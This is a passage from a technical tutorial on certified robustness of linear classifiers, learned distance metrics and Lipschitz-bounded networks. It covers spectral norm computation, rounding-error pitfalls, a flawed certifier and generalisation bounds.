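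Spectral normalisation divides W by σmax(W), which only rescales the matrix, so dividing diag(9, 1) by 9 leaves the radius at 0.663. For a single linear layer, normalisation therefore affects robustness only through the training loss, where only the ratio of the cap to the required margin matters. *LiST* (2026) describes the equivalent choice for networks whose Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1. Recent methods for such networks implicitly set the Lipschitz constant by adding a temperature to the training loss.

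Clipping every entry of W to the range from −c to c takes less computation and needs no singular values. It limits σmax(W), but only to c√(kd) when W has k rows and d columns. Luo and colleagues note that a small c can also cause vanishing gradients and reduce what the model can learn.

Frobenius, trace and log-determinant penalties act on all the eigenvalues or singular values at once, so a Frobenius penalty on W also shrinks directions that the attacker would never use. Penalising the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, tends to set some of them to zero. The log-determinant divergence from the identity is the sum of λᵢ − log λᵢ − 1 over the eigenvalues λᵢ of M. It is zero for Euclidean distance, 5.80 for M = diag(9, 1), and infinite for any metric that ignores a direction.

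Parseval networks use a related penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖_F, which pulls every singular value of W towards 1. If the penalty equals t after training, then σmax(W) ≤ √(1 + t). This bound is above 1 whenever t > 0, so the penalty cannot ensure a spectral norm of at most 1, contrary to what Luo and colleagues write.

### The gradient of the spectral norm

Let u₁ and v₁ be the left and right singular vectors for the largest singular value of W. Then σmax(W) = u₁ᵀWv₁, and if no other singular value is equally large, the gradient of σmax(W) is the matrix u₁v₁ᵀ. For diag(3, 1), the gradient has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so a gradient descent step lowers the 3 and doesn't change the 1. The gradient of λmax(M) is v₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is now the top eigenvector of M.

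The formula fails when the top singular values coincide. For W = diag(a, b) with positive entries, σmax is the larger of a and b, so it is not differentiable where a = b. At diag(3, 3), every unit vector v is a top right singular vector, and the software returns an arbitrary one. Suppose it returns the first axis. A step of 0.1 then gives diag(2.9, 3), whose spectral norm is still 3. It takes a second step, along the second axis, to lower the norm to 2.9. With 100 equal singular values, the same reduction would take 100 steps.

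The top singular values often coincide during training because the penalty lowers the largest one until it meets the next, and then both have to fall together. Even before they meet, the top singular vectors become unstable, and power iteration, the usual method for finding them, slows down.

At a crease, any average of the matrices uvᵀ over pairs of top singular vectors is a subgradient, a substitute for the gradient that still gives a linear lower bound on a convex function. At diag(3, 3), the average over the two axes is half the identity, and subtracting a small multiple of it lowers both singular values. Clipping also lowers all the large singular values together. Another option is to replace σmax with the smooth quantity (Σσᵢ^q)^(1/q) for an even number q, which is never below σmax, so the certificate stays valid. For diag(3, 3) and q = 8, it equals 3.27.

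The norms in the exact radii, ‖w_y − w_j‖ and ‖M(n − p)‖, are by contrast differentiable wherever they are nonzero, which is another reason to prefer them for a purely linear model.

### Adversarially robust metric learning

Wang and colleagues train a metric with adversarially robust metric learning (ARML), which minimises the average of ℓ(certified radius at x) over the training points x, where ℓ is a function that does not increase with the radius. When they calculate the radius at x, they leave x out of the stored points, because otherwise its nearest neighbour would be x itself.

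The full K-neighbour certificate compares every same-class point with every rival, which is too slow to repeat at each training step. For each x, ARML instead draws p at random from the ten nearest same-class points and n from the ten nearest rivals, measuring nearness with the current M. It then computes the signed triplet radius ρ(p, n) and updates the metric with the gradient of ℓ(ρ(p, n)). The gradient omits M's effect on which points are nearest.

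ARML stores a matrix G and sets M = GᵀG. Any G gives a positive semidefinite M, so the updates need no projection, and a G with fewer rows would give a low-rank metric. G starts as the identity, so the initial metric is Euclidean. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, including 1,000 passes over the data. They set ℓ(r) = −r, so training maximised the average signed radius.

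This choice of ℓ requires no ε, and the objective is bounded above because no metric gives a triplet a radius larger than the distance from x to the midpoint of p and n. However, the objective rewards extra radius equally at safe and vulnerable points. Sampling also replaces the minimum over rivals with an average, so one dangerous rival among ten gets only a tenth of the weight. The training objective is therefore not a certified bound, and the guarantee comes from running the certificate on the finished metric.

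On 1,000 MNIST test images with one nearest neighbour, the exact robust errors, in per cent, were:

| Metric | ℓ2 budget 0 | ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3 | 27.4 |
| NCA | 2.5 | 45.2 |
| LMNN | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| ITML | 7.3 | 92.8 |
| ARML | 2.4 | 22.2 |

NCA (neighbourhood components analysis) maximises the expected accuracy of a rule that picks neighbours at random, favouring close ones. ITML (information-theoretic metric learning) combines limits on pair distances with the log-determinant divergence. NCA made fewer errors than Euclidean distance on unaltered images but many more under attack. ARML had the lowest error in both settings, though it made only one fewer error than NCA on unaltered images.

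The gains over Euclidean distance were much smaller on some other datasets. On Pendigits, a set of pen-written digits, the error at a budget of 0.2 fell from 34.7% to 34.4%. On the USPS postal digits it fell from 58.5% to 56.5% at a budget of 1, and on Satimage from 86.4% to 83.9% at a budget of 0.3. With 1,000 test inputs, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the Pendigits result is not evidence of an improvement, and the USPS result is only weak evidence.

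The largest gain was on Splice, a dataset of DNA sequences. ARML reduced the error on unaltered inputs from 32.0% to 13.0%, and the error at a budget of 0.1 from 51.3% to 23.3%. Most of this improvement probably comes from learning which features matter, since NCA, which has no robustness term, reduced the two errors to 13.0% and 25.2%. ARML's advantage over NCA grew with the budget, to about eight points at 0.5. With eleven neighbours, however, NCA had the lower certified error at a budget of 0.1.

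ARML sometimes did worse than Euclidean distance with eleven neighbours, though never with one. On USPS at a budget of 2.5, the error under attack with eleven neighbours was 78.5% for ARML and 75.1% for Euclidean distance.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues objected that the compared methods were old and that four of the six datasets were easy. Another wanted a comparison with other metric learners designed to resist attacks. The competing methods also ran with default settings, so the table may understate how well they perform when carefully tuned.

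ARML trains in a reasonable amount of time. On USPS, 100 iterations took 146 seconds on a CPU, compared with 66 for LMNN, 95 for ITML and 481 for NCA. On a GPU, ARML took 10.6 seconds. If time grows in proportion to the number of iterations, the full 1,000 would take about 24 minutes on the CPU and less than two on the GPU.

### LMNN with a perturbation loss

Yang and colleagues add a term for the radius to an existing method instead of replacing its objective. LMNN minimises a weighted sum of two averages, the distance d_M(x, p) to same-class neighbours and the triplet hinge loss. The new method, LMNN-CR (for "certified robustness"), adds λ times the average perturbation loss, where λ is a penalty weight and not an eigenvalue. For a triplet with exact radius r and a target radius τ, the perturbation loss is

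max(0, τ² − r²) if x is closer to p than to n, and τ² otherwise

Write D for the distance margin, q for ‖M(n − p)‖², and P, N and Z for the matrices (x − p)(x − p)ᵀ, (x − n)(x − n)ᵀ and (n − p)(n − p)ᵀ. Since r² = D²/(4q), the gradient for a correctly ordered triplet with r below τ is

(D/2q)·(P − N) + (D²/4q²)·(MZ + ZM)

The term with P − N has the same direction as the gradient of LMNN's hinge loss, so it increases the distance margin. The term with MZ + ZM reduces ‖M(n − p)‖. The two terms cancel exactly along M. For the example triplet, their rates of change in that direction are −0.878 and +0.878. The perturbation loss therefore changes the shape of M, and the LMNN terms have to set its scale. Yang and colleagues instead describe the MZ + ZM term as controlling the scale.

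On MNIST, with λ set to zero and the other settings unchanged, training returned the zero matrix, presumably because the term that pulls same-class points together outweighed the hinge loss.

The gradient also does little for the inputs that most need a larger radius. It is proportional to D when D is small, so it is close to zero for a triplet that is barely in the right order and zero for one in the wrong order. In an artificial example by Yang and colleagues, points close to the other class gained less radius than points further away. Replacing τ² − r² with τ − r would keep the gradient from vanishing for correctly ordered triplets.

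After each gradient step, LMNN-CR computes the eigenvalues of M and sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the closest positive semidefinite matrix. The learning rate starts at 1, rises by 1% after a step that lowers the loss, and halves after one that doesn't. Training on MNIST took 391 seconds, compared with 370 for LMNN.

On the artificial dataset where LMNN had given more weight to the direction with the narrow gap, LMNN-CR gave more weight to the other direction. In the three-neighbour MNIST experiment, the mean radius rose from 0.153 to 0.223 and accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.2%, or 12 more images classified correctly out of 2,000. On the spoken-letter dataset Isolet, the mean radius rose only from 0.110 to 0.125.

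Yang and colleagues also replaced LMNN's term for same-class distances with other penalties on M, and these did about as well:

| Training objective | Mean radius, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Mean radius, Isolet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMNN | 0.153 | 90.6% | 0.110 |
| LMNN-CR | 0.223 | 91.2% | 0.125 |
| Triplet hinge + log-determinant penalty | 0.223 | 90.9% | 0.133 |
| Triplet hinge + capped trace penalty | 0.222 | 91.7% | 0.151 |
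| Capped trace penalty + perturbation loss | 0.226 | 92.0% | 0.156 |

The capped trace penalty encourages a low-rank M. On MNIST, it increased the mean radius as much as the perturbation loss did and gave higher accuracy. On Isolet, both general penalties gave a larger mean radius than LMNN-CR, and adding the perturbation loss to the capped trace penalty increased the radius only slightly. Much of the benefit of LMNN-CR may therefore come from restraining a metric that LMNN stretches too far, which simpler penalties can also do. A log-determinant term does not guarantee robustness, however. ITML uses one, and its error was 92.8% in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues tuned the weight of their log-determinant term, which may explain the difference.

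These experiments tested robustness with random noise, not attacks. The same noise lowered MNIST accuracy by 2.2 points for LMNN and only 0.4 for LMNN-CR, but this is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the same budget. Yang and colleagues report mean radii but no certified error at any budget, and the mean can rise while the radii of the most vulnerable inputs stay the same. Their comparison also omits plain Euclidean distance, which was more robust than most learned metrics in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

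A theorem in the same paper bounds the gap between training and test loss, and Yang and colleagues use it to argue that a larger τ should improve accuracy on new data. The bound depends on a count that grows exponentially with the number of features. For a dataset with two classes, nine features, 478 training points and τ = 0.2, the bound is about 11,000 times the largest possible loss. The evidence that larger radii improve accuracy therefore comes from the experiments, where LMNN-CR beat LMNN on nine of ten small datasets, mostly by less than a percentage point.

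### Ten impostors do not certify a decision

LMNN-CR builds its triplets from each point x, three of x's same-class neighbours and x's ten nearest rivals, which the LMNN literature calls impostors. It chooses the neighbours and rivals by Euclidean distance before training and keeps them fixed. A one-neighbour certificate is still valid if it leaves out same-class points, but it must include every rival. A rival outside the ten may be the easiest for the attacker to reach, especially after training has changed the metric.

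Suppose x = (0, 0), p = (0, 1) and M = diag(9, 1), with rivals at (1.5, 0) and (0, −2). The rival at (1.5, 0) is nearer to x in Euclidean distance and has a triplet radius of 0.711, while the one at (0, −2) is nearer under M and has a radius of 0.5. A method that kept only the Euclidean-nearest rival would give a radius of 0.711, which is too large because a perturbation of x of length 0.5 can make (0, −2) as close as p under M.

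A short calculation can turn a limited list into a valid certificate. Sort the rivals by their distance under the final M and compute exact triplet radii for the nearest ones. By the triangle inequality, every rival at an unsquared distance of at least t has a radius of at least

(t − √d_M(x, p))/(2√λmax(M))

Once this lower bound exceeds the smallest radius found so far, no later rival can lower the minimum. In the example, the rival at (0, −2) comes first and gives a radius of 0.5. The next rival is at distance 4.5, which guarantees a radius of at least (4.5 − 1)/6 = 0.583, so the search can stop. This certifies a one-neighbour decision. The three-neighbour vote in the MNIST experiments needs the K-neighbour certificate. The mean radius is an average over triplets and certifies neither decision.

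### Choosing ε, the objective and the penalty weight

If the application limits the attacker, ε should be that limit, in the units of the raw input. With one neighbour, no metric can certify ε at an input that has a rival within ε, because the attacker can move the input onto the rival. The share of validation inputs with such a rival is therefore a lower limit on the certified error, and is worth checking early. If this share is too high, metric learning will not help, and the model needs different features or different stored points.

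When no limit is known, the radii under Euclidean distance give a sensible range for τ. Yang and colleagues drew τ at random between zero and the 90th percentile of the Euclidean triplet radii, and found that accuracy depended more on τ than on any other setting. They selected τ by accuracy on unaltered data, and acknowledge that this may make it too small for strong perturbations. Selecting τ by certified error at the ε of interest would be better, using validation data held out from training and a limit on how much ordinary accuracy may fall.

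The hinge loss with ε times the exact norm inside it is the natural first objective for a linear classifier or a single linear metric. It is convex, and the required margin of 1 fixes the scale. Training on the radius, as ARML does, is a reasonable alternative if ε is unknown or the model should be robust over a range of budgets. Penalties and caps on σmax make more sense when the matrix is one layer of a larger model and no exact radius is available. Whatever the objective, Euclidean distance and a tuned log-determinant penalty are easy baselines to run, and either may be nearly as robust.

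The search for the weight of a separate spectral penalty can start at the values derived above, which are √2·ε for a linear classifier and 2ε times the average ‖n − p‖ for triplets. Those values come from loose bounds, so the search should concentrate on smaller ones, for example by dividing by three each time. For a perturbation loss like that of Yang and colleagues, a maximum weight of 4/τ² keeps the new term comparable in size to the LMNN loss, and their results on MNIST were stable over a wide range of smaller weights. Rescaling alone can lower σmax or λmax, so a fall in either during this search is not a sign of progress.

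If training is unstable or the matrix collapses to zero, ε can start at zero and increase gradually. Mafi and colleagues raised their perturbation budget linearly over the first 50 passes, and both ordinary and robust accuracy were lower without this warm-up. If the matrix still collapses at the full ε, the target is probably too large for the data, and the largest ε that keeps the matrix nonzero is a better initial target.

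## Checking that a certificate is valid

A mathematically correct certificate can still be false when a program computes it. Every certificate built on singular values or eigenvalues either divides by a norm or adds a norm to a loss. Overestimating the norm makes the certificate loose but still valid, while underestimating it can make the certificate false without any sign in the output.

### Computing the largest singular value

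Power iteration repeatedly replaces a vector v with WᵀWv and estimates σmax(W) as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. Each step turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. Since W stretches no vector by more than σmax(W), the estimate approaches the true value from below. For W = diag(3, 1) and initial v = (1, 1), the first two estimates are 2.236 and 2.984, and the true value is 3.

Suppose a regression model with this W has errors r = (3, 0) at some input, and ε = 0.5. The spectral bound on the squared loss is (3 + 0.5 × 3)² = 20.25, and the perturbation (0.5, 0) attains it. Using 2.236 instead of 3 for σmax gives 16.96, and using 2.984 gives 20.18. An attacker can exceed both values, so neither is a bound. Brau and colleagues warn of the same problem with radii, which come out too large when σmax is underestimated.

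More steps usually help, but the method can still fail from a bad starting vector. For diag(3, 1), the true value is 3, but the estimate stays at 1 if the method starts from (0, 1). If it starts from (0.001, 1), the first two estimates are 1.000004 and 1.0003, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would return about a third of the true value. A random start makes such cases unlikely, though not impossible.

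Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023, approaches σmax from above. It computes WᵀW, then repeatedly multiplies the result by its own transpose. Each product squares the singular values, so the largest one soon dominates the Frobenius norm. Taking the square root of that norm once for each product gives an upper bound on σmax(W). For diag(3, 1), the bound falls from the Frobenius norm of 3.162 to 3.009 after one product and 3.00006 after two.

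The bound converges most slowly when all the singular values of the matrix are equal. With 784 of them, the Frobenius norm is 28 times the largest singular value, the bound after five products is 11% too large, and the bound after eleven is 0.2% too large. The program has to rescale the matrix along the way because the entries grow quickly. Without rescaling, the largest entry for diag(3, 1) would have 489 digits after ten products.

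The Lanczos method takes the same kind of steps as power iteration but searches the whole subspace spanned by the vectors those steps produce. Its estimate is at least as good as power iteration's after the same number of steps, and often much better. Starting from (1, 1), the vectors from two steps span the plane, so the estimate is exactly 3. However, the estimate is still a lower bound, and starting from (0, 1) still gives 1.

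| Method, for k outputs and d ≥ k inputs | Error in σmax | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition | Tiny, in either direction | Order k²d |
| Power iteration | Too low | Order kd per step |
| Lanczos | Too low, usually by less | Order kd per step |
| Gram iteration | Too high | Order k²d, then k³ per product |
| Frobenius norm | Too high, by up to √k | Order kd |

For a linear classifier with ten classes, a full decomposition takes almost no time, so there is no reason to risk underestimating σmax(W). Lanczos is useful for matrices too large to decompose, but its result needs a separate check. A number s is at least σmax(W) exactly when s²I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. A Cholesky factorisation can test this without finding any eigenvalues. For s = 2.984 and W = diag(3, 1), the top left entry of s²I − WᵀW is about −0.1, so the test rejects s. The same test applies to λmax(M) for a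 learned metric, with sI − M in place of s²I − WᵀW.

### Rounding error

The triplet x = (0, 0), p = (0, 1), n = (1, 2) with M = diag(9, 1) has an exact radius of 12/(2√82), or 0.66259 to five places. Rounding this to the nearest thousandth gives 0.663, which is a false certificate because a perturbation of length 0.6628 can bring x closer to n than to p. The radius has to be rounded down to 0.662 for the certificate to be valid. Computer arithmetic can cause the same error at a later digit, because it also rounds to the nearest value.

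*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that attackers can exploit this in linear classifiers. They computed the exact radius |w·x + b|/‖w‖ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, took a step of that length towards the decision boundary, and tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors. They counted successes by two standards. Under the weaker standard, the perturbation's length, as computed by ordinary software, must not exceed the computed radius. Under the stricter standard, an upper bound on the perturbation's true length must not exceed that radius.

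As the number of inputs grew, the success rate for random classifiers levelled off at about 50% by the weaker standard and 5% by the stricter one. They also trained 45 linear support vector machines, one for each pair of MNIST digits. By the weaker standard, the attack worked on at least one image for 44 of the 45, with success rates of up to 23.24%. By the stricter standard, it worked for 11, with rates of up to 0.16%. If the exact certificate were valid, all these rates would be zero.

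The errors can be tiny. In one MNIST example, the computed radius was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place, which hardly matters for an image. But subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't always work. Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier with inputs of 3.3 billion and correspondingly small weights, for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. The true radius was above 10¹⁶, so subtracting a small fraction of the radius would have covered the error. That can fail for other classifiers, because a score near zero may be the difference between two large numbers, with a rounding error larger than the score.

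Interval arithmetic gives a guarantee. It replaces each number with an interval that contains the true value, and each operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the lower end of the final interval is a valid radius. With interval arithmetic, the success rate on random classifiers fell to 0% by both standards.

A loose certificate usually, but not always, has enough slack to absorb rounding errors. In the same experiments, a neural network verifier that should be conservative wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 successful attacks on a very small network.

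### Formally verified certifiers

Ordinary programming errors can do far more damage than rounding. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a certifier that Leino and colleagues released for networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

One flaw was in the power iteration, which rescaled the vector to length one after each step. To avoid division by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. If the weights are very small, this constant is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate of σmax shrinks with it. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42% of test images as correctly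 classified and robust at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Attacks within that budget succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images, all of them certified, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

That result should have looked suspicious even without an attack. The network's ordinary accuracy was 98.45%, so the certifier had certified almost every correct answer from a network that had no robust training. At the same budget, the best exact result in Voráček and Hein's comparison was 73.0%.

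The program also mishandled ties. It should have excluded only the winning class from the list of rivals, but it excluded every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the program certified the input at any budget. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was that, with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, so the program certified every input at every budget.

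Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets a mathematical specification. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and Gram iteration instead of power iteration. To keep the fractions short, it truncates each matrix entry to 16 decimal places after every product, then increases the norm by a bound on the resulting error. It takes square roots by Heron's method, which replaces a guess g for √a with the average of g and a/g. That average is never below √a, so stopping early still gives an upper bound.

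The proof barely reduced certified robustness. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the new program certified 95.74% of MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for the older program on the same network. Attacks left 97.46% of the decisions unchanged, so the true share of robust images lies between 95.74% and 97.46%. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, but this is done only once per network. Certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. For a purely linear classifier, the program would need no Gram iteration because it uses the exact differences between rows in the last layer.

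The proof relies on some unproved assumptions. Dafny accepts the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, which is hardly a concern. A more important assumption is that the classifier computes with real numbers. The deployed classifier uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding may change a close decision. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about training, since some recent methods use reduced precision to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. Computing the norm from the final stored weights is therefore safer than trusting the training constraint.

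### Mistakes that void a guarantee

Other errors come from setting up the calculation incorrectly, and neither exact arithmetic nor a verified program will catch them. The table lists five, with examples that reuse the small matrices and triplets from earlier sections where possible.

| Mistake | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in standardised units | A radius of 1 is only 0.3 in raw units if every feature has a standard deviation of 0.3 | Multiplying all raw data by 10 and refitting leaves the radius unchanged, when it should grow tenfold |
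| Preprocessing left out of the matrix | With Euclidean distance after D = diag(2, 1), the radius is 0.849, not 1.414 | An attack on the raw input succeeds inside the radius |
| Rival points omitted | A list of rivals chosen by Euclidean distance gives 0.711 instead of 0.5 | The radius falls when the list grows |
| Training points compared with themselves | Storing x = (0, 0) as its own neighbour raises the radius from 0.5 to 1 | One-neighbour training error is zero |
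| Norm mismatch | The three-class example has an ℓ2 radius of 0.671 but an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 | Changing each coordinate by slightly more than 0.5 changes the decision |

Unit errors are easy to make when copying published settings. For example, Yang and colleagues standardised their ten small datasets and then scaled each input to length one, so radii computed on those data apply to the processed inputs, not the raw ones.

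Unlike the other mistakes, comparing a training point x with itself still gives a correct radius. The radius of 1 holds for a classifier that stores x, but it is a poor estimate for new inputs, which the classifier does not store. Leaving x out, as ARML does in training, gives a fairer estimate.

A norm mismatch can also occur on the output side. Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants with separate norms for inputs and outputs. Suppose a two-class model has weight rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each score changes by at most 1 per unit change in the input, but the gap between them can change by 2. The factor √2 in the spectral radius applies only to a constant that measures the whole output vector in ℓ2, which here is σmax(W) = √2. Using the per-score constant of 1 instead would make the radius 41% too large.

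A certificate can be valid even if it was computed with a wrong constant. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave the Lipschitz constants of the softmax and sigmoid functions as 1, when the correct values are 1/2 and 1/4. Because the old values were too large, certificates that used them were smaller than necessary but valid.

### Testing a certificate with attacks

The basic test is to attack the complete system, from raw input to final decision, within the certified radius. One successful attack proves the certificate false, but a failed attack does not prove it valid, because the attack may be too weak. The test should therefore use the strongest attack available.

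For linear models and triplets, the best attack is known, so the test can check an exact radius from both sides. No attack should succeed just inside the radius, and the best attack should succeed just outside it. In the example with M = diag(9, 1), the best attack moves x along M(n − p) = (9, 1). A step of length 0.662 leaves x closer to p, and a step of 0.663 brings it closer to n. If the best attack fails just outside the radius, the certificate is valid but is not the exact radius its formula should give. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the test has to use all the stored points, or it will repeat any mistake in the list of rivals.

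The size of a violation helps identify its cause. An attack that succeeds at 90% of the certified radius suggests a wrong formula, a missing matrix or a norm that is too small. If attacks succeed only when the perturbation's size differs from the radius in the last few digits, the cause is more likely to be rounding. Standard attacks such as projected gradient descent are unlikely to find rounding violations, so Jin and colleagues had to search among neighbouring floating-point vectors.

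Two further checks can be done without running an attack. The first is to multiply all the weights and biases of a linear classifier by 10⁻⁶. This changes no decision, so every certified radius should stay the same. Because of its scaling flaw, the certifier by Leino and colleagues would fail a version of this test that shifts scale from one layer to the next. The second is to certify an input with tied top scores, which should always receive a radius of zero.

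Even when no attack succeeds inside the radius, the attack error and the certified error may differ widely. For a single linear output or a one-neighbour classifier with exact verification, the two errors should agree, so any gap means that the attack is weak or the code is wrong. For an eleven-neighbour vote, a wide gap is normal and does not show whether the model is fragile. Running a stronger attack and a tighter bound on a small sample of inputs will often show whether the gap comes from the attack or the bound.

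### From test inputs to new data

A certified radius applies to one model at one input. It requires no assumption about where the input came from, so a radius computed for any new input is also valid. The certified robust error of a test set is an average, and using it to predict the error on future inputs requires that they come from the same source as the test set.

With 10,000 test inputs, the sampling error of this average is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about half a point for Wong and Kolter's certified error of 5.82%. With 1,000 inputs, it can be three points. Choosing among many models on the same test set adds uncertainty. For 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate, gives a margin of 1.4 points for one model fixed in advance and 2.0 points for the best of 100.

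These margins don't apply to training data, because training has already adapted the model to that data. Learning theory has bounds that hold for every model in a class at once, including the one that training selects. Many of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, worked out how an attacker changes this quantity for linear classifiers. Suppose the weights satisfy ‖w‖_s ≤ C, the attacker has an ℓa budget of ε, and there are m training points with d features. Then

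adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + εC · max(d^(1 − 1/a − 1/s), 1)/(2√m)

The extra term comes from the penalty ε‖w‖* in the worst-case margin. This penalty is the same at every training point, so it can match random labels only through their average, which is typically about 1/√m. The power of d appears because the penalty uses the dual of the attack norm, while C limits a different norm of the weights.

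For ℓ∞ attacks on images with d = 784 pixels, the dimension factor in the bound is 28 if the ℓ2 norm of w is limited and 1 if the ℓ1 norm is limited. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows with d in the same way, so a better proof cannot remove this factor. Their result supports limiting the dual of the attack norm, or any ℓs norm with a smaller s. But an ℓ1 limit of C allows far fewer weight vectors than an ℓ2 limit of C, and the smaller class may not contain a good classifier.

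For example, suppose a model is trained on 12,000 images with pixels between 0 and 1 and a root-mean-square length of 9.4, about the value for MNIST. With an ℓ2 limit of C on the weights and ε = 0.1, the ordinary complexity is at most 9.4C/√m, and the attacker adds 1.4C/√m. If the training loss falls from 1 at the decision boundary to 0 at a score of C, then with 95% confidence the adversarial error on new data exceeds the average worst-case training loss by at most 23 percentage points, less than three of which come from the attacker. A test set gives a far more precise estimate of the adversarial error.

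For deep networks, earlier bounds of this kind also grow with depth and width. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, removes that growth, but the new bound shrinks more slowly than the earlier ones as data are added, and more slowly still when the input has more dimensions.

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, use Rademacher complexity for a problem closer to metric learning. A model learns features from an input x, a similar point and an unrelated one, and a later classifier assigns each input to a class by comparing its features with class averages. They prove that the average adversarial loss on later two-class tasks is at most

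(adversarial feature loss − q·ℓ(0))/(1 − q) + a sampling term

Here q is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and ℓ(0) is the loss when the model cannot distinguish the similar point from the unrelated one. If there are ten equally common classes, ℓ is the hinge loss, and the adversarial feature loss is 0.2, the first term is 0.11. Robust features therefore carry over to later tasks, provided that both points in each similar pair come from the same class and the later tasks use the same classes.

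### Generalisation bounds for learned metrics

Pairs and triplets complicate the statistics because each training point appears in many of them, so they are not independent. A thousand points form a million ordered pairs, but they carry only a thousand points' worth of information. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* handles this by dividing the labelled input space into K cells. If replacing each point of a training pair with another from the same cell changes the loss by at most some tolerance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

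|true loss − training loss| ≤ tolerance + 2B·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training points rather than pairs, and δ is here a probability. The square root bounds how far the share of training points in each cell can differ from the true share, summed over all cells. A pair draws on these shares twice, hence the factor of 2, and for triplets the factor is 3.

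Yang and colleagues apply the triplet version to their certified metric with

K = |Y|(1 + 2/τ)^p

where |Y| is the number of classes, τ is the target radius and p is here the number of features. The second factor is a standard limit on how many balls of radius τ it takes to cover a ball of radius one. For two classes, ten features and τ = 0.5, K is 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million. The bound falls below the largest possible loss, and so begins to say anything at all, only with more than 240 million training points.

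Raising τ to 1 reduces K to about 118,000 and the required number of points to about 1.5 million. However, the bound assigns the maximum loss B to every triplet with a radius below τ, and a larger τ puts more triplets in that group.

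## Certificates when a deep network computes the features

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things. Many systems therefore pass the image through a deep network φ first and apply a linear, nearest-neighbour or prototype classifier to its outputs, called features. The certificates for these classifiers apply to changes in the features. Turning them into guarantees about the image requires a limit on how much φ can stretch distances.

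### The composition rule

Suppose the decision stays the same while the features are within a distance r of φ(x), and suppose that

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r/L

Then no perturbation of length up to r/L changes the decision, because it moves the features by at most L · (r/L) = r, and the decision is constant within that distance. Khan and colleagues state the rule for a φ that satisfies the inequality at all inputs, but their proof uses the inequality only between x and inputs within r/L of it. This condition is weaker than requiring a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

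The certified radius r/L can depend heavily on which pairs of inputs the constant L covers. Take φ(t) = t² for inputs between −1 and 1, with x = 0 and r = 0.25. The stretch between two arbitrary inputs can approach 2, which gives a radius of 0.125. The stretch from x to t is |t|, which is at most 1, so measuring only from x doubles the radius to 0.25. For inputs within 0.5 of x, the stretch is at most 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.5, the exact value. A constant that holds only within a distance ρ of x can't certify a radius larger than ρ, however large r/L is. The slope of φ at x is zero, so using it as L would wrongly certify an infinite radius.

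The rule also divides by the largest stretch regardless of the direction of the attack. In the earlier four-point example with M = diag(9, 1), where φ is linear, this gave a radius of 0.167, while the exact radius was 0.5.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

If one map stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, their composition stretches them by at most L₁L₂, as Luo and colleagues prove for functions in general. The ReLU activation never increases a distance, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is a valid L for a ReLU network. Finding the smallest valid L for the whole input space is NP-hard even with two layers.

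The product of the layers' norms is often far larger than L, because the two are equal only when each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) together multiply every vector by 3, but the product of their norms is 9. With ten such pairs in a row, the product overstates L by a factor of 59,049. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reduces this error with a term that measures how well the top directions of neighbouring layers line up.

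Activations make the product of the layers' norms an even looser bound on L. For example, a network that maps a number t to (t, −t), applies ReLU and adds the results computes |t|, for which L = 1. Its two matrices each have norm √2, so the bound is 2. The bound is too large because the product includes both hidden units, although at most one is active at any input.

A large gap between class scores doesn't make up for an unknown Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues show how the scores of an ordinary ResNet-56 change around one CIFAR-10 image. The correct class leads by 10.2 at the image, but a perturbation of length 0.07 is enough to erase that lead. In the same comparison, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at a CIFAR-10 image.

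### Layers with a constant of 1

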